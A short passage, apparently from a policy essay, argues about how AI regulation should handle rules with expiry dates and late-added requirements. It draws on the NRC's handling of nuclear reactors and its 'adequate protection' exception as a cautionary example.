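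The strongest objection to all these devices is that rules which are easy to repeal may disappear when people need them most. A company in a hurry to release a model will lobby hardest against the rule that blocks the release. Legislators could reduce this danger by putting a few essential protections into ordinary law with no expiry date, and setting expiry dates for the more detailed rules.

AI regulators should decide on the essential protections early, because late changes cost reactor owners so much. They could avoid much of this kind of expense by applying new requirements only to models whose training has not begun, though they would need an exception for serious dangers in models already in use. The NRC's exception for "adequate protection" shows how broad such a clause can become if the law does not define it.
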